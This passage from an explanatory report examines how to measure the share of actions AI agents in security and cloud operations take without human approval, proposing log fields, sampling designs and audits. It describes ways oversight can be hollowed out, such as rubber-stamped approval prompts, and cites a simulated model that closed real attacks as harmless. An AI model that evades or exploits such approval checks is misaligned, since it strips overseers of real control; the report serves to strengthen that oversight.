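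Kai's 32% may include organizations that require human approval. Campus Technology's *AI Attacks Push Organizations Toward Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* (2026) says these 32% allow automated remediation "without human approval", but SecurityInfoWatch doesn't include those words. Campus Technology may have taken them from Kai's full report. Without them, the figure could also count a company whose software installs a patch only after an engineer approves it. According to SecurityInfoWatch, more than 60% of respondents said that validation of fixes and automated actions still require human intervention.

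Pulumi's 19% describes engineers who run cloud systems, which is a different job. The closest match is between Darktrace's 14% and Kohgadai's roughly 17% of all respondents, and even that is partly coincidental. None of the 45 pairs is comparable enough to rank one company or group above another.

### Different permissions and hidden labor

Even with the same units and mix of work, firms' figures would still differ in several ways, including how they treat standing approvals. If an administrator had signed the policies behind the invented team's 4,000 unapproved actions, a company that counts a signed policy as human approval would report 0% instead of 80%.

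Reviewing actions after the event causes a similar problem. Malik's autonomy scale has a level at which agents act and a person reviews the result afterward, and a higher level at which agents act in approved categories without human involvement. At both levels, agents act without approval for each action. But one company could reasonably leave the reviewed incidents out of its count of incidents resolved "without human intervention", and another could include them.

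Rule-based automation makes AI figures harder to compare across firms. Before the Azure group introduced AI agents, it had 847 runbooks (written procedures for common faults), about 60% of them partly automated. According to Malik, it then spent three months standardizing its rules and four months on AI that only made recommendations. Agents may therefore have taken over many incidents that rules could already resolve. A company that started without such rules might add more automation than Azure did and still report a lower rate. Companies whose logs don't label agents' actions can't tell them apart from actions taken by rules.

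Readers also cannot tell from a product's name what a figure covers. Vectra AI compared eleven vendors' definitions of an "agentic SOC" and found that the vendors disagree on whether it is autonomous.

Customers of the same provider also authorize different actions. Sophos offers "custom playbooks" and "customizable engagement models", so its 52% figure is an average across customers who made different choices. Suppose two providers use identical software that isolates a laptop without approval only if the customer has allowed it. If customers who allow this account for 80% of one provider's isolations and 30% of the other's, the providers will report 80% and 30%.

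Approval policy alone can change a figure, as a simulation in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) shows. Researchers fed a language model's verdicts on 73 attack cases into a response simulator and changed only the approval policy.

| Policy | Human reviews a day | Attacks contained | Median time to contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person reviews every alert | 76 | 32 | 28.7 minutes |
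| Software acts on confident verdicts | 6 | 17 | 8.9 minutes |

If each review covered one alert, the share of alerts handled without a person rose from zero to 92%, although the alerts and the model stayed the same. Automation was faster but contained about half as many attacks, partly because the model closed some real attacks as harmless. It also took 16 actions a day, 2 of them against harmless activity, such as isolating an engineer who was working on an incident. Raising the confidence required for an automatic isolation from 0.8 to 0.95 reduced the total to 14 actions a day and those against harmless activity to 1.3. Two companies with the same product could therefore report different numbers because they set this one threshold differently.

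Finally, figures may differ in how they count work that an outside provider does by hand. Sophos's analysts handle the cases that AI doesn't close. For a customer with 100 cases, AI might close 52 and those analysts might handle the other 48, leaving none for the customer's own staff. If a survey firm asked how much of the work is automatic, the customer's IT manager could understandably answer "all of it."

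This could affect many survey responses, since 85% of Darktrace's respondents prefer to get new SOC capabilities as a managed service. It could also hide change. In Kohgadai's survey, 20% of respondents named replacing an outside security provider as a reason they adopt, or would adopt, AI. If AI then takes actions that the provider's analysts used to approve, the company's share of actions taken without human approval rises, but its own staff may notice no difference.

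### What a careful reader can still infer

An overall share sometimes sets limits on the share for one class. If S is the overall share and p is the fraction of the total that belongs to the class, then:

lowest possible share for the class = (S − (1 − p)) / p

highest possible share for the class = S / p

Results below 0% count as 0%, and results above 100% count as 100%. For the invented team, S is 80% and high-impact actions are 10% of the total, so the limits are 0% and 100%, which rule nothing out. The formulas are more useful when the overall share is close to 0% or 100%. If a company took only 2% of all its actions without approval, and high-impact actions were again 10% of the total, it took at most 20% of its high-impact actions without approval.

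Azure's 96.6% is informative only about large categories of incidents. People were involved in the other 3.4% of qualified incidents, so if one category made up 10% of the total, agents must have resolved at least 66% of it without a person. But the group had 47 categories by the end, so an average one would make up about 2% of the incidents, and people could have been involved in every incident in it. An engineer can't use the 96.6% to learn how often agents resolve an uncommon type of fault.

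Other figures from the same company can help show what a percentage covers. Malik reports that the Azure group recovered 40% of its on-call engineering time. If agents had resolved 96.6% of everything that reached the on-call engineers, the saving should have been much larger, unless the few remaining incidents took most of the time. It seems more likely that qualified incidents were only part of the work, or were the quick ones. Malik's advice to start with frequent, simple incidents fits either explanation.

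A change within one company is usually easier to establish than a difference between companies, provided the company keeps measuring the same thing. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions in a Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. This is fairly good evidence that staff stepped in less often per session, but not per action, because the number of actions in a session may also have changed.

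Even when the definition stays fixed, a change in the population can make figures hard to compare. Anthropic also tracked how long Claude Code works before it stops, across all its users. The longest stretches, measured at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February. Anthropic suspects that the decline came from this larger, more varied group of users and from people returning from holiday projects to office work. If so, individual users may have been giving the agent as much freedom as before, which could be tested better by following the same users over time.

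Azure's figure has the opposite problem, because the definition of "qualified" changed when the group grew from 12 categories to 47. Monthly rates for the original 12 categories would show whether agents were resolving more of the same kinds of incident. Without those rates, the growth in categories supports only the weaker inference that agents were probably resolving more incidents without a person at the end of the six months than at the beginning. Even that may not hold if agents lost authority over some large categories or if faults in those categories became rarer.

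## What an independent measurement program would need

Companies' figures are hard to compare mainly because each company chose its own units and definitions. An independent program would have to set the definitions first, collect counts from companies that did not volunteer, and check some of those counts against the original records. Other industries have tried most of these steps, and the program could learn at least as much from their mistakes as from their successes.

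### A fixed list of actions

Under rules from 2014, California required companies testing self-driving cars to report each year how often the cars left autonomous mode, which the state called a disengagement. A disengagement counted only if the technology failed or safe operation required the driver to take over, and each company judged for itself when a takeover had been required. Google's first report listed 341 disengagements in about 424,000 miles and left out thousands that Google considered routine. A competitor with an equally good car would have looked far worse if it had reported every takeover. The reports also didn't adjust for where the cars drove, so a company that tested on quiet suburban roads had an advantage over one that tested in central San Francisco.

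In 2016, Uber used a bigger gap in California's definition of an autonomous car to begin testing in San Francisco without a permit. It argued that its cars didn't meet the definition because they needed a person to monitor them. California revoked the cars' registrations, and Uber moved them to Arizona. A security vendor could make the same argument about almost any AI agent that an analyst can watch. The program should therefore count the actions of people and all software first, and only then separate AI agents from rule-based software.

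It should also fix the classes of action in advance. A first list might look like this, with the least serious class at the top:

| Class | Likely harm from a mistake | Can someone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantine an email or file | A message arrives late | Yes |
| Restart a service | A short interruption | No, but the service usually resumes |
| Isolate a workstation | One person can't work | Yes, apart from the lost time |
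| Disable an account | One person loses access to everything | Yes, apart from the lost time |
| Roll back a release or change a live configuration | Many customers lose a feature | Usually |
| Isolate or shut down a server | Many customers lose a service | Yes, apart from the outage |
| Delete data or a whole environment | Permanent loss | Only from a backup |

People will disagree about the order, since a bad rollback can do more damage than deleting a test database. A shared list is more important than a perfect order, because a company that wrote its own list could count an isolated payment server as just another isolated machine.

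The definition of each class also has to state what the action applies to. Zhao and colleagues point out that in Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many machines, an action can apply to a whole service, one running copy of it, or the machine underneath. On "serverless" platforms, where the cloud provider manages the machines, customers generally can't restart a particular copy at all. A company that uses only such platforms may report no restarts, and the program should record its share for this class as undefined rather than 0%.

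Kubernetes keeps adjusting the system to match its settings. If an agent changes the number of copies of a program from 10 to 200, Kubernetes starts the other 190 by itself. Counting each start would add 190 rule-based actions to the total for one decision by an agent. It might be better to count one action for each target that a person or program selected. The agent's change would then count as one action, and a playbook that selects 40 mailboxes would count as 40.

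### The minimum record

For each action, a company would need to record eight facts.

| Field | What goes in it | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Action | What changed, on which target, and when | Disabled one account at 2:14 a.m. |
| Class | An entry from the fixed list | Disable an account |
| Acting identity | The account that made the change | soc-agent-3 |
| Chosen by | Person, rule, AI agent or unknown | AI agent |
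| Type of approval | Per-action, standing, veto window, none or unknown | Per-action |
| Approver | An ID for the person who decided | Analyst 17 |
| Time to decide | Seconds from the display of the request to the decision | 11 |
| Later reversal | When, by whom and why | 9:05 a.m., by Analyst 22, false alarm |

The fourth field records what chose the action, because definitions of an agent vary widely. Lassiter and Bent describe an older research tradition that counts even a program with fixed condition-action rules as a "reactive" agent.

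The program has to let companies answer "unknown" when they can't tell whether a human approved an action. Otherwise, a company with poor logs would have to guess, and its guesses would look as reliable as another company's records. When Anthropic had Claude classify tool calls, it included choices such as "not inferable" for every question. Counting the unknowns also lets the program calculate the highest and lowest possible share of actions taken without approval.

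Decision time should start when the request appears on the approver's screen, because starting when the ticket opens would mostly measure time spent in the queue. If an analyst approves fifty requests with one click, all fifty records should carry the same batch number. For a standing approval, the approver is whoever authorized the class of action, and the date of that authorization replaces the decision time.

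The last field is the only one about whether the action was right, and it needs to include the reason for any reversal. Analysts reconnect an isolated laptop after cleaning it, so a reversal alone doesn't mean the isolation was a mistake.

Two open log formats could record most of this information. OpenTelemetry, a standard way for programs to report what they are doing, has conventions for naming an agent and the tool it called, and companies can add their own fields. Anthropic mentions it as one way for users to see what Claude Code does. Claude Code can export an event for each permission decision, with a field that separates a one-time answer from a permanent one or a rule in the settings, which is close to the distinction between per-action and standing approval. The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF), which AWS, Splunk and other companies launched in 2022, is a common format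 for security logs. Its remediation category includes types such as "isolate" and "restore" that could supply part of the action list. However, a company that doesn't record who approved an action would leave the approver field empty in either format.

### What American standards could supply

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on several of these fields but hasn't finished any standard that would require them. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (February 2026), Booth, Fisher and colleagues asked the public how agents could log their actions in a tamper-proof way and how to tie those actions to human authorization. Their possible test cases include agents that take or recommend security actions and agents that deploy software, which together cover much of the work discussed here. The paper drew over 600 formal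 responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), the outline of a November conference session. NIST plans to produce a practice guide with example systems built from commercial products.

In the meantime, it has published two blog posts. The first, NIST's *Back to the Future*, recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, linked to the person or system that operates it. The acting-identity field is of little use without them. The second, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), followed in late October.

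A separate NIST project may be the best place for an approval field. SP 800-53, NIST's general catalog of security controls, already includes requirements to log what happened, when and where it happened, the outcome, and the identities involved. An overlay adapts that catalog to one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists overlays for single agents and for groups of agents as proposed use cases. ("Super intelligence" is the term US agencies have had to use for AI since an executive order in September 2026.) So far, the only outline on the project's page covers predictive AI. If the agent overlays added the type of approval and the approver to the existing log requirements, many organizations that follow the catalog would have most of the minimum record.

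Adoption would still be mostly voluntary outside the government. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* aims for "industry-led" standards, so the companies the program would measure will have a lot of influence over what the logs contain.

An independent program couldn't rely on incident reports to count actions taken without human approval. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) asks companies that train or evaluate powerful agents to keep evidence and notify the government after a control incident, and says the same practices may suit companies that deploy such agents. But an event is a control incident only if an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's policies or controls. An agent that isolates a laptop under a standing approval is following instructions and breaks no policy or control, so the notifications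 would omit nearly all the actions the program has to count.

### What the EU's AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act requires logs from AI systems it classifies as high-risk, but that category probably excludes most systems that take cloud and security actions. A high-risk system must record events automatically and allow human oversight, and the organization that uses it must keep the logs for at least six months.

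None of those duties applies yet, because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since July 27, postponed them. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, they start on December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the act and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Technical standards are also late. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

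The act's listed uses include critical infrastructure, digital infrastructure among it, but only a "safety component" of that infrastructure counts as high-risk. The act's explanatory text (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*) excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity, so most SOC agents seem to fall outside the high-risk category. Many cloud repair agents probably do too, because the European Union has narrowed the definition to exclude systems intended solely for functions such as performance optimization.

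The European Commission's draft examples include an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing center. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's summary of the draft guidelines, adds systems that supervise another system with a safety function. So the act would probably not require logging for an agent that restarts a store's checkout service, but it might for an agent that manages the fire alarm controller in the same building.

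Even where the duties apply, oversight under the act means that people can understand, override and stop a high-risk system, not that they approve each action. The only systems whose logs must identify the people who verified a result are those used for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. For other systems, a company could probably comply even if its unapproved share were 100%.

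### Companies that would rather not take part

Verizon's annual *Data Breach Investigations Report* shows that rivals will pool sensitive data. The first editions, in 2008 and 2009, used only Verizon's own cases. The US Secret Service became the first outside contributor in the 2010 edition, and contributors now include other law enforcement agencies and competing security firms. The 2025 edition covered 22,052 incidents, 12,195 of them confirmed breaches. Verizon converts all the data into a shared vocabulary called VERIS, so that "phishing" means the same thing for every contributor. This shared vocabulary is the strongest evidence that a common list of actions could work.

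However, the contributors to Verizon's report choose to take part, and they change from year to year. If a firm that specializes in ransomware joins, ransomware may appear to rise. Verizon does not claim that its findings represent all breaches. The report also doesn't count failed attacks, so readers can't use it to calculate how often attacks succeed. Similarly, a program that collected only unapproved actions couldn't calculate their share of all actions.

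Voluntary product tests also lose the companies with the least to gain. In 2025, Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks did not take part in MITRE's ATT&CK Evaluations, a well-known test in which the nonprofit imitates real attackers.

Refusals to take part could bias the estimate. Suppose, as an invented example, that every invited company has the same number of account lockouts and 30% of the companies take part. Those companies carry out 5% of their lockouts without human approval, while the companies that refuse carry out 25% without it. The true share is 19%, but the program would estimate about 5%, even if it collected more lockouts from the participating companies.

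The program therefore needs a sampling frame, which is a list of companies compiled without regard to their interest in the subject. Financial regulators, for example, keep registers of the banks they supervise, and many countries keep a register of all businesses. The program would draw companies at random from such a list and require them to answer if it had the legal power. Otherwise, it could at least publish the refusal rate and compare the companies that agreed at once with those that needed several reminders.

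Every sample should include a few very large operators, because they can largely determine the overall share. Suppose 399 companies each disable 100 accounts in a month, 5 of them without approval, and one cloud provider disables a million, 900,000 of them without approval. The overall share is 87%, although the share at nearly every company is 5%. Both figures are useful, so the program should publish the overall share and the share at a typical company, along with a separate combined share for the very large operators.

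### How many actions and how many companies

If every action were independent, the required number would come from the usual formula:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the expected share and d is the acceptable margin. For a share of 5% and a margin of 1 percentage point, n is 3.84 × 0.0475 / 0.0001, or about 1,825 actions.

Actions at the same company aren't independent, because the same settings and the same managers lie behind all of them. After seeing 20 lockouts at a company that requires approval for every one, a researcher learns almost nothing from the next 30. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying n by the design effect:

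design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

m is the number of actions from each company, and ρ is the correlation between actions at the same company. It is 0 if companies don't differ and 1 if each company either always or never requires approval. A value of 0.2 would result, for instance, if about one company in five left 24% of its lockouts unapproved and the others left none.

With 50 actions per company and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.2, or 10.8. The program would need about 19,700 actions from nearly 400 companies.

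| Actions per company | Design effect | Actions needed | Companies needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,825 | 1,825 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 5,110 | 511 |
| 50 | 10.8 | 19,710 | 395 |
| 500 | 100.8 | 183,960 | 368 |

Collecting 500 actions from each company instead of 50 reduces the number of companies the program needs by only 27. Even with unlimited actions from each, it would need 365 companies. The program should therefore spend its money on recruiting more companies rather than on collecting more data from each.

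The correlation between actions at the same company is the weakest part of the calculation, because nobody has published one for this kind of work. With 50 actions per company, a correlation of 0.05 would require 126 companies and a correlation of 0.5 would require 931. The higher correlation may be closer to the truth for some classes of action, since a product setting often applies to every action of a kind. Companies that bought the same product may also have kept the same defaults, which would further reduce the information in the sample.

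A smaller program could accept a wider margin. With 100 companies and the original correlation of 0.2, the margin is about 2 points, so an estimate of 5% would mean roughly 3% to 7%. That is enough to distinguish a class of action that software rarely takes alone from one that it usually takes alone. Each group described separately needs its own sample, so a 1-point margin for both hospitals and banks would require nearly 400 of each. The same companies can supply figures for all seven classes of action, although the less common classes will have wider margins.

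### Counts instead of logs

Companies will object, with good reason, to handing over logs that contain employees' names, server addresses and details of past attacks. The program doesn't need those logs, because it could send each company a standard query to run on its own systems and collect only the totals.

A monthly return has at most 140 totals, one for each combination of seven classes of action, four possible entries for what chose the action, and five for the type of approval. It also gives the number of reversals for each total and the number of very fast decisions for the 28 totals with per-action approval. That makes at most 308 numbers, none of which identifies a person or a machine.

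A company's return could still help an attacker. If attackers knew that a certain bank's software disables accounts without human approval, they could trigger false alarms to lock out its security staff. The organization that holds the returns should therefore publish only group totals and delete each company's figures once it has checked them. It also has to make sure that no one can find a company's figures by subtracting one total from another. If it publishes a total for ten banks and later one for nine of the same ten, anyone can work out the tenth bank's figure. Anthropic took a similar precaution with its customers' data by dropping any cluster of similar actions that came from too few customers.

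Small companies could fairly object to the time that reporting would take. If each of 400 companies spent 40 hours a year on its returns (an invented figure), the total would be 16,000 hours, or about eight full-time jobs. The first year would take longer because many companies would have to change what they log. An MDR provider could reduce the work by running one query for thousands of its customers. It would also have to count its own analysts' actions.

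### Checking the counts

Someone has to inspect the systems directly, because a company could run the program's query only on its most carefully supervised department. Independent tests of antivirus products have had a similar problem. In 2015, three testing organizations found that the Chinese company Qihoo 360 had submitted products with one detection engine switched on, while most of its users got a different one by default. The tests were accurate, but only for a version of the product that few people had.

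An inspector should make two kinds of spot check. The inspector would first pick some reported approvals at random and look for the original records behind them. If 300 approvals all turn out to be real, the inspector can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of reported approvals are false. To find actions that nobody logged, which the first check can't do, the inspector would then start from the affected systems, for instance from a server's own list of restarts, and check that each restart appears in the company's count.

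Newer logging tools could make the first check easier. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes an open-source audit trail that an AI vendor runs but can't edit, and that its customers can verify. *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (Poireault, 2026) describes a standard that uses hardware to authenticate the evidence of what an agent did. With either one, an inspector would have less reason to worry that somebody had rewritten an approval later, but would still have to look for missing entries and ask whether the approver had read the request.

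### Empty approvals and published targets

The easiest way to lower the share of actions taken without human approval is to add approval prompts that nobody reads. NIST compares the fatigue these prompts cause to an attack in which criminals with a stolen password send login requests to the victim's phone until the victim accepts one.

Suppose a company's agents take 800 of 1,000 actions without approval. The company adds an approval prompt to each of those 800, and staff accept them all within a second. Its unapproved share drops from 80% to zero, though nobody is making more decisions than before. The count of very fast approvals would expose this, but the company could then disable the approval button for the first ten seconds. The program would then need to plant faulty requests at a few companies to see whether staff reject them.

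This kind of gaming is likely only if somebody rewards a low number. That could happen, because a statistic can easily become a requirement. In California, newspapers ranked self-driving companies by miles per disengagement, and by 2020 even Waymo and Cruise, which ranked near the top, were publicly arguing that the figure was a poor measure. A driver who knows that each takeover will hurt the company's ranking also has a reason to delay taking the wheel.

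The program can make its results harder to misuse. It could refuse to rank companies and could publish each share next to the reversal rate for the same class of action. If analysts reverse 1% of account lockouts made without approval as mistakes, but 4% of those that people approved, a rule requiring more approvals would be hard to defend. The comparison would need care, since people probably get the harder cases. Vendors, by contrast, may want to advertise a high share, so the program also shouldn't certify individual products.

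### Who could run it

A regulator could require answers and already has a list of companies, but companies would trust it least, because reporting 900 unapproved lockouts might lead to an investigation. A national statistics office avoids much of this problem. The US Census Bureau, for example, can require companies to answer its business surveys, and the law bars it from passing their answers to regulators. It has little experience with security logs, so it would need outside help with the definitions and spot checks.

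Insurers are the only candidates that know which customers later suffered losses, so they could test whether a high unapproved share predicts claims. However, they see only companies that buy cyber insurance, and customers will be tempted to give flattering answers if they expect accurate ones to raise their premiums. In 2022, Travelers went to court to cancel a policy because a customer had misstated on its application how it used multi-factor authentication, a login check that asks for a second proof of identity. Travelers discovered this only after the customer suffered a ransomware attack. An insurer that waits for a claim before checking answers would find errors only among companies that had already suffered a loss.

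An industry body could move fastest because its members write the log formats. But they also sell the products, and might well adopt a definition of "handled" that suits them all. A university has the least to gain from any particular result and the most experience with sampling, but it cannot compel companies to answer.

The work is probably best split among a university group that writes the definitions and publishes the method, a statistics office that collects the counts, and independent auditors who do the spot checks. American aviation has divided a similar job since the 1970s. Pilots report safety problems to NASA, which removes their names before the reports reach the Federal Aviation Administration, the agency that can penalize them.

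### A cheap first pilot

A university or insurer could begin with 20 companies, one month of data, and three classes of action: disabling accounts, isolating computers and rolling back releases. These actions are common enough to count in many companies, and mistakes in them affect people immediately. No statistics office will start with 400 companies, and it would be a mistake to try before anyone knows whether ordinary logs contain the information the record requires.

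The pilot's 20 companies wouldn't be a random sample. Even if they were, the margin around a 5% share would be more than 4 points, with 50 actions of a class from each company and a correlation of 0.2. The pilot should therefore not publish a national estimate. It could give a rough first estimate of the correlation, which determines whether a full program needs about 100 companies or about 900. It would also show how many hours a return takes and how often two people classify the same action the same way.

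Researchers could inexpensively check the approval field by inspecting each agent's code, the approach in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*. If the code blocks a lockout until a person responds, the approval step is real, even if the person is careless. If the agent only has a written instruction to ask first, the researchers would need to look for lockouts that it carried out without asking.

The most useful result may be the number of actions whose approval can't be traced. If the 20 companies can't say who or what approved 30% of their lockouts, and they report that 5% had no human approval, the true share could be anywhere from 5% to 35%. Better logs would then improve the estimate far more than adding another 380 companies would.
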